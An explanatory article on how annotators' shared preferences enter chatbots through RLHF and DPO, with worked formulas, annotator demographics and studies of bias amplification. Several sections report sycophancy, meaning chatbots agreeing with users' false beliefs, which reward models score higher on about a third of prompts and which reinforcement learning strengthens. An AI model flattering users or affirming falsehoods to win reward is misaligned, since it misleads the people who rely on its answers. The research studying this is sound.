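# How annotators' preferences and persuasive styles pass into chatbots through preference learning

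## How are chatbots trained on people's preferences, and who are the people?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that generate text piece by piece. Their makers train them further to answer questions and follow instructions, partly by using people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Researchers call these people annotators. Some are paid workers, and others are ordinary users who vote or click a rating. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator judged better. Preference learning is any training method that adjusts a model to produce answers like the preferred ones.

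In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) compares two possible replies to a user who says they are panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user that they will be fine, and to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply first acknowledges that this sounds stressful and that the reaction is normal, then suggests one quick practice run, choosing the one or two points that matter most, and rest. Neither reply contains an error, and the advice is much the same. An annotator who chooses the warm reply might like the sympathy or the tip about one or two points, or might simply find the other reply curt. The label used in training contains only the prompt, the two replies and the annotator's choice, not the reason for it.

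### From predicting text to answering questions

The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI had also put through the later stages of training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

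In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, using about 13,000 prompts with answers written by its annotators. This stage already teaches the model a writing style, so a habit in the finished chatbot need not come from preference labels.

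The developers then collect the labels. OpenAI asked its annotators to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The labels covered about 33,000 prompts, and more than 96% of the material was in English. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how workers at Anthropic held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they chose one of two replies, and the conversation went on from there. They could also mark how strong their preference was, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

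### The reward model

No company can ask a person about every answer a model produces during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what annotators would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r$, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

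$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the warm reply has a reward of 1.3 and the blunt one 0.8. The difference is 0.5, $e^{-0.5}$ is about 0.607, and $1/(1 + 0.607)$ is about 0.62, so the reward model predicts that 62 annotators in 100 would pick the warm reply. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change it.

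Training fits the reward model to the labels by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the whole collection. When the warm reply's reward is 0.5 higher than the blunt one's, a label favouring the warm reply contributes a loss of 0.47 and a label favouring the blunt one contributes 0.97. Each label for the blunt reply therefore lowers the difference more than each label for the warm one raises it. With enough labels on the pair, these effects balance when the predicted share of choices equals the actual share. A 62 to 38 split among annotators therefore produces a reward difference of about 0.5, whether the 62 were responding to substance or to tone.

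Real reward models follow this pattern fairly closely. Bai and colleagues compared predicted probabilities with their workers' actual choices and found a very good match for a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels. But they saw significant failures in this match once training had pushed a chatbot towards much higher scores.

### Optimisation, and the shortcut around it

In the last step, the chatbot generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in this step, without any additional human labels.

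The reward model only approximates what people want, and a chatbot trained on nothing but its scores can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore penalise it for straying from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference learning. Training looks for the chatbot $\pi$ that maximises the average of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,s(x,y),\qquad\text{where}\quad s(x,y)=\ln\pi(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

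Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The shift $s$ is zero for an answer whose probability has not changed, and it grows as the answer becomes more probable. A smaller $\beta$ lets the reward change the model more. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, so an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was in the reference model incurs a penalty of 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.046. The two replies to the panicking speaker differ by 0.5 in reward, more than ten times as much, so training can turn a modest preference into a strong tendency.

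Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dates from May 2023 and reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. The maximisation above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Solved for the reward, this gives $\beta\,s(x,y)+\beta\ln Z(x)$, with the shift $s$ taken for the best chatbot $\pi^*$. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer, it drops out when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing but that difference. Developers can therefore put the chatbot's own probabilities where the rewards used to stand, and minimise

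$$-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)\big]\Big)$$

with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Each label widens the gap between the two, measured against the reference model. This does not guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely: Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further. The basic form of DPO also works through a fixed stock of answers, frequently ones that other models wrote, while RLHF scores what the chatbot itself is producing at that moment. Both methods take the same labels as their evidence of what people want.

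### Who the annotators are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. OpenAI used a screening test to select people who were good at spotting harmful text and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. The contractors got detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

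Anthropic recruited more loosely, mainly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Bai and colleagues chose their regular workers for their writing, expecting good writers to be good judges too, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. When the researchers made that selection, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. In a related Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), 324 US workers tried to provoke harmful answers, and about 50 of them made about 80% of the attempts. The number of workers can therefore overstate how many people's preferences a dataset mainly reflects.

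These annotators agreed with one another only moderately. OpenAI's contractors made the same choice about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward models had picked up individual annotators' quirks. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four, and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for annotators whose labels had been in the training data. So most of what the reward models had learned was common to the pool, though the test could not detect leanings that the whole pool shared.

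Both companies surveyed their annotators in this early period, and the results now belong to history.

| | Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI contractors | Bai and colleagues, general workers | Bai and colleagues, select workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

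Of the 19 OpenAI respondents to a voluntary survey, 22% (four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a study of how this training makes chatbots persuasive, Lodoen and Orchard cite a secondary source and put Filipinos and Bangladeshis at 50% of all OpenAI's crowd workers, but the original table supports only 44% of those who answered the survey. The annotators also varied by project. Those for an earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American.

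Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. Whether that is a defect depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes several possibilities. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to settle how a system should behave. Authority of that kind would require a random or representative selection of people, and choosing annotators by a screening test or for their eye for good prose does not provide one. Coyne also finds that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for such choices, or none.

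Users now supply judgments too. ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies and asks which is better, many chat interfaces have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and visitors to the public site Arena compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. This could greatly widen the pool of people whose preferences are used. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) counted 193 countries whose users could give OpenAI feedback in January 2024. According to Lambert, though, only some products use these choices in training, while others use them just to compare versions.

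### What is known about training today

Lambert, whose book is current to the end of November 2026, calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. Professional annotators, usually hired through outside vendors, produce the data for the most popular models. A small contract might last six weeks and cost around $500,000, with weekly deliveries and long, negotiated instructions. No open model's makers have released both fully open human preference data and an account of how they collected it. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave, but outsiders cannot see how the company turns it into instructions for annotators. Lambert's list of open questions in the field includes who the annotators are and whether they are a diverse group. The small surveys from 2022 therefore still provide some of the few figures available.

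AI models now supply some of the preference labels. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a written principle to choose between two answers, and its choice becomes the label. A human label costs about a dollar, sometimes more than ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. A more recent technique gives an AI judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five museum artifacts. Its criteria include that the answer has exactly five artifacts and that the language is engaging and stimulates curiosity. Preferences about style can therefore enter training through rubrics as well as through annotators' choices.

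Other tasks can be scored without anyone's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether, for example, a mathematical answer is correct, and the result is the reward. Tülu 3, from 2024, combined about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning with about a million preference pairs and some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, emphasised reasoning over preferences. Its developers ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems at large scale and brought in reward models for general preferences in a final, mixed stage. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models for different skills and then teach a single model to imitate them all, which makes it even harder to trace a habit of the finished chatbot to one source.

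Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and he expects that AI feedback will never replace it entirely. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. This seems to understate human bias, since a taste that most annotators share does not average out over thousands of labels as noise does. AI judges may also pass on such tastes, because they have usually been trained through preference learning themselves.

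Preference learning is one part of a chatbot's training. Pretraining supplies most of the knowledge, and training on tasks with checkable answers supplies a growing share of the skill in mathematics and programming. According to Lambert, preference learning mainly shapes the style of the language and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, which account for the difference between a warm reply and a blunt one.

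## How does a bias that annotators share become a habit of the model?

Suppose annotators judge the substance of answers well, but when two answers are equally good, they more often choose the one that opens with a sentence of sympathy. A sympathetic opening is an attribute, meaning a feature that an answer has or lacks. Other attributes include Markdown formatting (such as bold type, headings and bullet points), hedges, praise of the user and the use of a dialect. A shared bias is a preference annotators have in common for an attribute, apart from the quality of the answer. Even if the bias is slight, with annotators choosing the sympathetic opening six times in ten, preference learning can produce a chatbot that opens with sympathy nearly every time.

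### From six choices in ten to nearly always

In the exact solution behind DPO, the ideal chatbot $\pi^*$ gives each answer its probability in the reference model times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled. Take two answers to the same prompt that differ only in the attribute, $y_+$ with it and $y_-$ without it. Dividing one probability by the other removes the rescaling term:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_-\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\;e^{\,(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-))/\beta}$$

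Training therefore multiplies the odds of the version with the attribute by a factor that depends on β and on the difference in reward between the two versions. The reward gap is the difference in average reward between answers with the attribute and answers without it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, each pair of versions differs in reward by this gap, and training multiplies the odds of the attribute appearing at all by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$.

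The annotators' choices determine the gap. If they pick the version with the attribute 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices with a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The factor is then 1.5 raised to the power 1/β.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Rate after training, from 50% | Rate after training, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% | 86% |

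The annotators split 60 to 40 in every row, and only β changes. The gap of 0.405 represents that split, but in the last step of training it is extra reward for every answer that has the attribute, and the objective does not require the chatbot to reproduce the split.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived the same result and noted that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. That raises the annotators' preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power. If annotators prefer one answer 80 to 20 and β is 0.1, the ideal chatbot gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Even where people barely care which of two synonyms a sentence contains, the ideal chatbot would almost always use the same one.

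The bottom row of the table looks more reasonable if the 40% were mistaken, because a chatbot that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time is then better than one that reproduces the minority's mistakes. The effect that turns a shared taste into a habit also makes the chatbot reliably correct when annotators' judgments of correctness are noisy. Slocum and colleagues found in their own training runs that some overweighting of the majority helped.

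The last column shows how much the result depends on the reference model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the trained model matches the annotators' proportions only if β is 1 and the reference model is evenly balanced between the answers. With no penalty, a 51 to 49 preference would produce a chatbot that gives only the majority's answer. With β at 1 and a reference model that shows the attribute in 10% of its answers, the rate rises only to 14%, far below the 60% of annotators who like it. An attribute that the reference model never produces stays at zero however much annotators like it. So a chatbot's habits depend both on what annotators preferred and on what pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had already made likely.

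### Where real training departs from the formula

At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a 60% preference for an attribute would multiply its odds by about 640 million. Real chatbots are far less uniform than this, because the formula describes an ideal that training only approaches.

It assumes that training continues until no further improvement is possible, whereas developers stop after a limited number of steps. It also assumes that the probability of each answer can be adjusted separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change that helps on one prompt affects its answers to others. The reward model is also imperfect, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that strong optimisation can push a chatbot towards answers for which the labels give little evidence of the right reward. The simple multiplication holds only if all else is equal,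 and attributes usually occur together. For instance, a sympathetic opening also makes an answer longer.

Stopping training early weakens the effect, but Xiao and colleagues argue that this cannot remove it, because the target that training moves towards is itself skewed. The formula predicts the direction of the change well but its size poorly.

### When other things are not equal

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens without the assumption that answers are otherwise alike. Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating users more than the facts or good judgment support, and they study the case of agreeing with a user's false belief. The mathematics applies to any attribute. Their β measures the strength of optimisation and is the inverse of the β used here, so the formulas below differ slightly from theirs.

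Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it does not. The average of $g$ is then the rate of the attribute. Since the ideal chatbot weights each of the reference model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, its rate is the reference model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ alone. Subtracting the old rate leaves

$$\text{new rate}-\text{old rate}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

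The attribute becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that answers with the attribute tend to have larger weights. This can happen even if nobody rewarded the attribute itself. For example, if sympathetic openings mostly occur in longer answers and annotators prefer longer answers, sympathetic openings will become more common too.

For an attribute that is simply present or absent, the covariance can be written out:

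$$\text{new rate}-\text{old rate}=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the old rate, $m_1$ is the average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ among answers with the attribute, and $m_0$ is the average among the rest. In the example with β at 0.1, $m_1$ is 57.7 times $m_0$, and by the formula the rate rises 48 percentage points from 50%, as in the table.

Shapira and colleagues conclude from the factor $p(1-p)$ that if a model is accurate enough that it almost never agrees with a false belief, training has very little to amplify, because $p$ is close to zero. This holds under weak optimisation, but a small β can produce a large increase even when $p$ is close to zero. In the worked example at β = 0.1, an attribute found in 1% of the reference model's answers would appear in 37% of the trained model's answers.

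When the penalty is strong and optimisation therefore weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the change in the rate is approximately

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\times\text{reward gap}}{\beta}$$

In this regime only the average rewards matter, so an attribute becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average. In the worked example, the approximation gives a rise of 10.1 percentage points at β = 1, compared with 10 in the exact calculation. At β = 0.1 the approximation no longer holds, because it gives an impossible rise of 101 points from a start of 50%.

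Stronger optimisation gives the highest rewards more influence, which can even reverse the direction in which training shifts the model. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user has a reward of 1. Of the answers that correct the user, 99 in 100 have a reward of 0, and one exceptionally good answer has a reward of 3. The average reward is 1 for agreement and 0.03 for correction, and at β = 1 agreement becomes more common. At β = 0.1, where optimisation is stronger, the rare correction has a weight of $e^{30}$ against $e^{10}$ for an agreeing answer, and agreement all but disappears. Knowing that annotators favour an attribute on average is therefore not always enough to predict how heavy training will affect it.

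### Which choices produce the gap

The reward gap comes from the labels, but only some labels bear on it directly. Shapira and colleagues use mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, because a choice between two agreeing answers doesn't show whether the annotator prefers agreement to correction. For each mixed pair, they calculate the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the share who choose it to the share who don't. Their measure of bias is the average over all mixed pairs. This average equals the reward gap when the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators exactly and there are enough labels.

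Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward, because a win rate doesn't measure how lopsided the losses are. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, a log-odds of 0.85. The other 10% are so bad that annotators choose them only once in 10,000 comparisons, a log-odds of −9.2. Agreement then wins 63% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds is −0.16, so weak optimisation would make agreement rarer.

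Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so Shapira and colleagues also bounded the error. Let ε be the average difference between the true and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The reward gap is then at least the measured bias minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ at 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22, so a bias of 0.405 still guarantees a positive gap. If the bias is no larger than the subtracted term, the bound doesn't guarantee a positive gap. They constructed an example with four possible answers in which the bias in favour of agreement is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07.

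### A test with agreeing and correcting answers

To test whether reward models in use have such a gap, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from public test sets, mainly TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and used versions that put pressure on the model. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer and added that they were "really not sure". In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt the researchers generated 128 replies, telling the model to support the user's view in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. An agreeing reply says that the user is basically right and that the body converts the tissue, while a correcting reply says that this cannot happen.

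Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three models, though the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest, and it was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Replies that corrected the user scored higher on most prompts, so these models do not reward agreement as a general rule. But they scored the wrong reply higher on about a third of prompts, which is a lot for questions of fact.

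The researchers next looked at best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. This involves no further training, so the result doesn't depend on the idealised assumptions about training. If half of all answers have an attribute that raises the reward, and nothing else affects the reward, the best of four answers has that attribute 94% of the time, however small the increase in reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where correction had scored higher.

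Together, the two halves of this result show that optimisation strengthens whichever side the reward model favours. This is partly expected, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The main uncertainty was whether a gap measured on one model's replies would carry over to another's, and it did. The researchers also compared a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with a version of it after reinforcement learning. The later version was more sycophantic, which fits the theory, but a single pair of models is weak evidence.

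Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that, in the scoring test, a model told to support the user may also write in a more encouraging or assertive way. They did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so part of the gap may be a preference for style. Not every prompt contains a clear error. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue. The test also starts with finished reward models, so it cannot show which labels produced the gap.

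### An experiment with planted names

Tracing a bias from the labels to the chatbot requires knowing what the bias was, so Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) simulated the annotators in *BA-DPO*. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which GPT-4 had scored the quality of each answer, and added signatures to most of them. The 89 first names in the signatures came from published studies of discrimination and word associations, which used them as typical names of white women, white men, black women or black men. The surnames were neutral.

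In 2,887 of the pairs, the two answers were both unsigned or had the same name, so only quality could be a reason to prefer one. In 1,462 pairs, the same answer appeared twice under names that differed in gender or race, so quality was equal. In the remaining 2,828 pairs, both the answers and the names differed, so quality and bias could favor different answers.

Sixty simulated annotators, in three groups of 20, then voted, and each pair of answers received four votes. The votes followed the Bradley-Terry model, with GPT-4's scores as quality and each annotator's own bonus for a woman-coded or black-coded name. The bonuses averaged about 1.0 in log-odds for each attribute, so an annotator with the average bonus would choose the answer with the favoured name about 73% of the time when the two answers were equal in quality. The three groups had similar average bonuses for gender, but one group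 leaned slightly against black-coded names. The researchers chose the direction of these biases, and they stress that the experiment follows a marker in a text through training and does not measure prejudice.

They trained the reference model on answers with random signatures so that it had no preference of its own. Then they ran ordinary DPO for 1,000 steps with β at 0.1. The table gives the probability that the model uses a favoured name when it signs an answer.

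| Model | Woman-coded, before | Woman-coded, after | Black-coded, before | Black-coded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.498 | 0.964 | 0.517 | 0.991 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.465 | 0.967 | 0.521 | 0.986 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.466 | 0.988 | 0.503 | 0.995 |

In the pairs with identical text, the woman-coded name had won about 72% of the votes. The smallest model's chance of choosing that name rose from 50% to 96%, well above the rate in the labels. The theory predicts this amplification, and it appeared in three models from different families when the researchers controlled the cause.

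Real training also stops far short of the ideal. A log-odds of 0.95 in the votes, divided by a β of 0.1, should multiply the odds by $e^{9.5}$, or about 13,000, but the measured odds rose only from roughly 1 to 27. The votes on the black-coded names were closer, at about 67%, because of the group that leaned the other way. The formula therefore predicts a smaller change for those names, but the model moved further on them. One possible reason is that language models process names in fragments, and many of the black-coded names begin with the same fragment, so a vote for one may also make the others more likely.

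The fragments affect what a reader would see. Ferrara and colleagues calculated the rates from the probabilities of all 89 names, and by that measure the small reference model was balanced. But 79% of the signatures it wrote had a black-coded name. The usual settings for generating text discard unlikely continuations, which removed many of the white-coded names and kept the few beginnings that the black-coded names share. After DPO, three names (Latisha, Latonya and Latoya) made up 87% of the signatures. Someone who looked only at the written answers could have mistaken part of this for the annotators' bias, and would have missed that the model started out balanced.

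The experiment tested the mechanism under favourable conditions, because the simulated annotators voted exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. It shows that DPO can pick up a shared bias and amplify it, but not that human annotators have biases of this kind or strength. With real annotators, the same researchers found a clear effect on length and hardly any on the rate of Markdown.

### Why one annotator's quirks mostly stay out

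Each of the 60 simulated annotators had a different bonus for the names, but the model learned only what they had in common. Ferrara and colleagues explain this by splitting annotator $k$'s bias $\theta_k$ into the average of the whole group and a personal deviation:

$$\theta_k=\bar\theta+\varepsilon_k$$

The average part of the bias adds the same amount to the reward of every answer that has the attribute. That amount depends only on the prompt and the answer, so a reward model or a chatbot trained by DPO can learn it. Each annotator's deviation from the average depends on who is judging. A chatbot's input doesn't identify the annotator, so its answer probabilities can't favour the attribute for one annotator and avoid it for another. The deviations can affect those probabilities only as an average across the votes.

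Opposing deviations do not cancel exactly, because the labels combine annotators' votes rather than their log-odds. Suppose one annotator leans towards an attribute with a log-odds of 3 and another leans against it with −1, for an average of 1. The first chooses the attribute 95% of the time and the second 27%, so together they choose it 61% of the time, a log-odds of only 0.45. Strong leanings shift the combined vote less than their log-odds suggest, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. The same happened with the race-coded names, where the 60 annotators had an average bias of 1.13 but their votes on otherwise identical answers had a log-odds of 0.70.

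A bias counts as shared here if it appears in many of the labels, even if only a few annotators hold it. Where a few workers produce most of the labels, as at Anthropic, a quirk common to a handful of them could dominate the average. The argument also assumes that the text doesn't reveal who the annotator was. If one person judged all the medical questions, a model could learn that person's taste as a feature of medical answers. Anthropic's workers wrote the prompts whose answers they judged, so the model may also learn a little of each worker's individual taste.

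Working conditions can also bias annotators' judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these distortions could plausibly affect a model's behaviour when many annotators share them and training retains them. One worker's bad afternoon would only add noise to the data, but a deadline that makes everyone skim could favour responses that look good at a glance.

Collecting more labels measures a shared bias more precisely but does not remove it. With 100 votes, a true preference of 60% might easily be measured as 55% or 65%. With 10,000 votes, the estimate will usually fall within a percentage point of 60%, so the reward model learns the bias more accurately.

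### Bias or quality?

Ferrara and colleagues proved that the bias cannot be found and subtracted from the labels alone. In their model, annotator $k$ judges an answer by its true reward $r$, plus a bias $\theta_k$ if the answer has the attribute. If we add any amount $c$ to the true reward of every answer with the attribute and subtract $c$ from every annotator's $\theta_k$, the sum stays the same for each annotator and each answer, and so does the probability of every vote.

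Suppose annotators choose an answer signed Emily Miller over an identical answer signed Greg Miller 73% of the time. The name may add nothing to the answer's quality, and the annotators may have a bias of 1.0 toward it. The answer may really be better by 1.0 when Emily signs it, and the annotators may be impartial. Or the name may add 0.4 to the quality, and the bias may be 0.6. All three explanations predict the same 73%, so hiring more annotators from the same population can't distinguish them. Pairs in which Emily signs both answers don't help either, because her name then adds the same amount to both sides.

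If enough annotators have judged the same pairs, we can tell from their votes how they differ from one another. If one chooses Emily much more often than another, the difference must come from the annotators, since they saw the same answers. But we can't tell from the votes how much bias they all share, and that shared bias is the part a chatbot can absorb.

Ordinary preference learning has no term for bias, so it counts the annotators' entire shared preference as reward, including any part that comes from bias. Correcting this requires something from outside the labels, such as a decision that a name should not affect the reward, a target for how often the name should appear, or some judgments from people known to be impartial.

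The decision is easy for a signature, since hardly anyone thinks a first name makes an answer better. It is harder for sympathy, because the kind words in the warm reply may have made it better for someone panicking about a presentation, or may only have pleased annotators who weren't about to give one.

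## What do annotators reward besides a correct answer?

A single choice of a warm reply over a blunt one doesn't show why the annotator preferred it. With thousands of choices, researchers can check which attributes the preferred answers tend to have. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this for seven public datasets. They removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and programming problems, so their results mostly concern what people choose when correctness doesn't determine the better answer.

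### Finding attributes without guessing them first

Movva and colleagues first identify how answers differ, and only then look at which answers annotators chose. This method can find preferences that nobody suspected. Earlier studies usually could not, because researchers picked an attribute in advance, such as length, and tested whether annotators liked it.

The researchers first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's captures how the two differ, but not in a form a person can read. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct these differences from a limited set of features. The network has 32 features per dataset and uses about four of them for any one pair of answers. Because it can use so few at once, each feature tends to capture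 one recognisable contrast, such as refusing a request versus fulfilling it.

Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which an ingredient is especially strong and describes the contrast in a short phrase, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that phrase to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop any ingredient whose description doesn't fit those pairs.

Only then do the choices come in. For each attribute, the researchers fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

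$$P(\text{A chosen})=\sigma(a+b\,z+c\,\ell)$$

Here $z$ is how much more of the attribute answer A has than answer B, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts. The term $c\,\ell$ accounts for length, so $b$ reflects the attribute's effect when the answers are equally long. The researchers then calculate how much A's predicted win rate rises when A, rather than B, has more of the attribute.

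On the voting site LMArena, also called Arena, Markdown formatting has an effect of +19 percentage points. Because the researchers shuffled which answer counted as A, this means the answer with more Markdown wins about 59.5% of comparisons and loses 40.5%. In the worked example above, training could turn almost the same split, 60 to 40, into a near-constant habit.

The attributes explain much of what makes answers win, but how much varies by dataset. On average, predicting annotators' choices from the attributes gives 67% of the improvement over guessing that a reward model gives on the same data. The figure is 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, the labels from Anthropic's crowd workers, so most of what swayed those workers remains unexplained. For one dataset, annotators had written down their reasons, and about 60% of these matched at least one attribute that the method had found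 in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen attributes.

### What wins, and where

The table gives some of the larger effects, in percentage points of win rate at equal length.

| Dataset | More likely to win | More likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting, +19 | Refusing the request, −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity, +14 | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting, −14 |
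| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment, +44 | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics, −14 |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions, +36 | Prose instead of lists, −48 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice, +31 | A brief reply without substance, −12 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A reflective, essay-like answer, +10 | Fulfilling a harmful request, −34 |
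| Tülu 3 mixture | Coherent, fluent language, +43 | A short, minimal answer, −34 |

People across the datasets like answers that address the question directly and use structured formatting. Most other preferences depend on where the labels come from. Flippant jokes raise an answer's chances of being preferred on Reddit and LMArena but lower them in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favour an informal tone, which PRISM's participants dislike. The Reddit data also differ from the rest because people wrote the answers, and an answer counts as preferred if it got at least ten upvotes and twice as many as its rival.

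Preference datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. On LMArena, a refusal wins about 35% of the time. When Movva and colleagues read the strongest examples, they found that the model had usually been right to refuse and that voters had chosen the unsafe alternative. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers the win rate by 14 points. Developers commonly mix the two datasets, and so train on conflicting labels about refusals.

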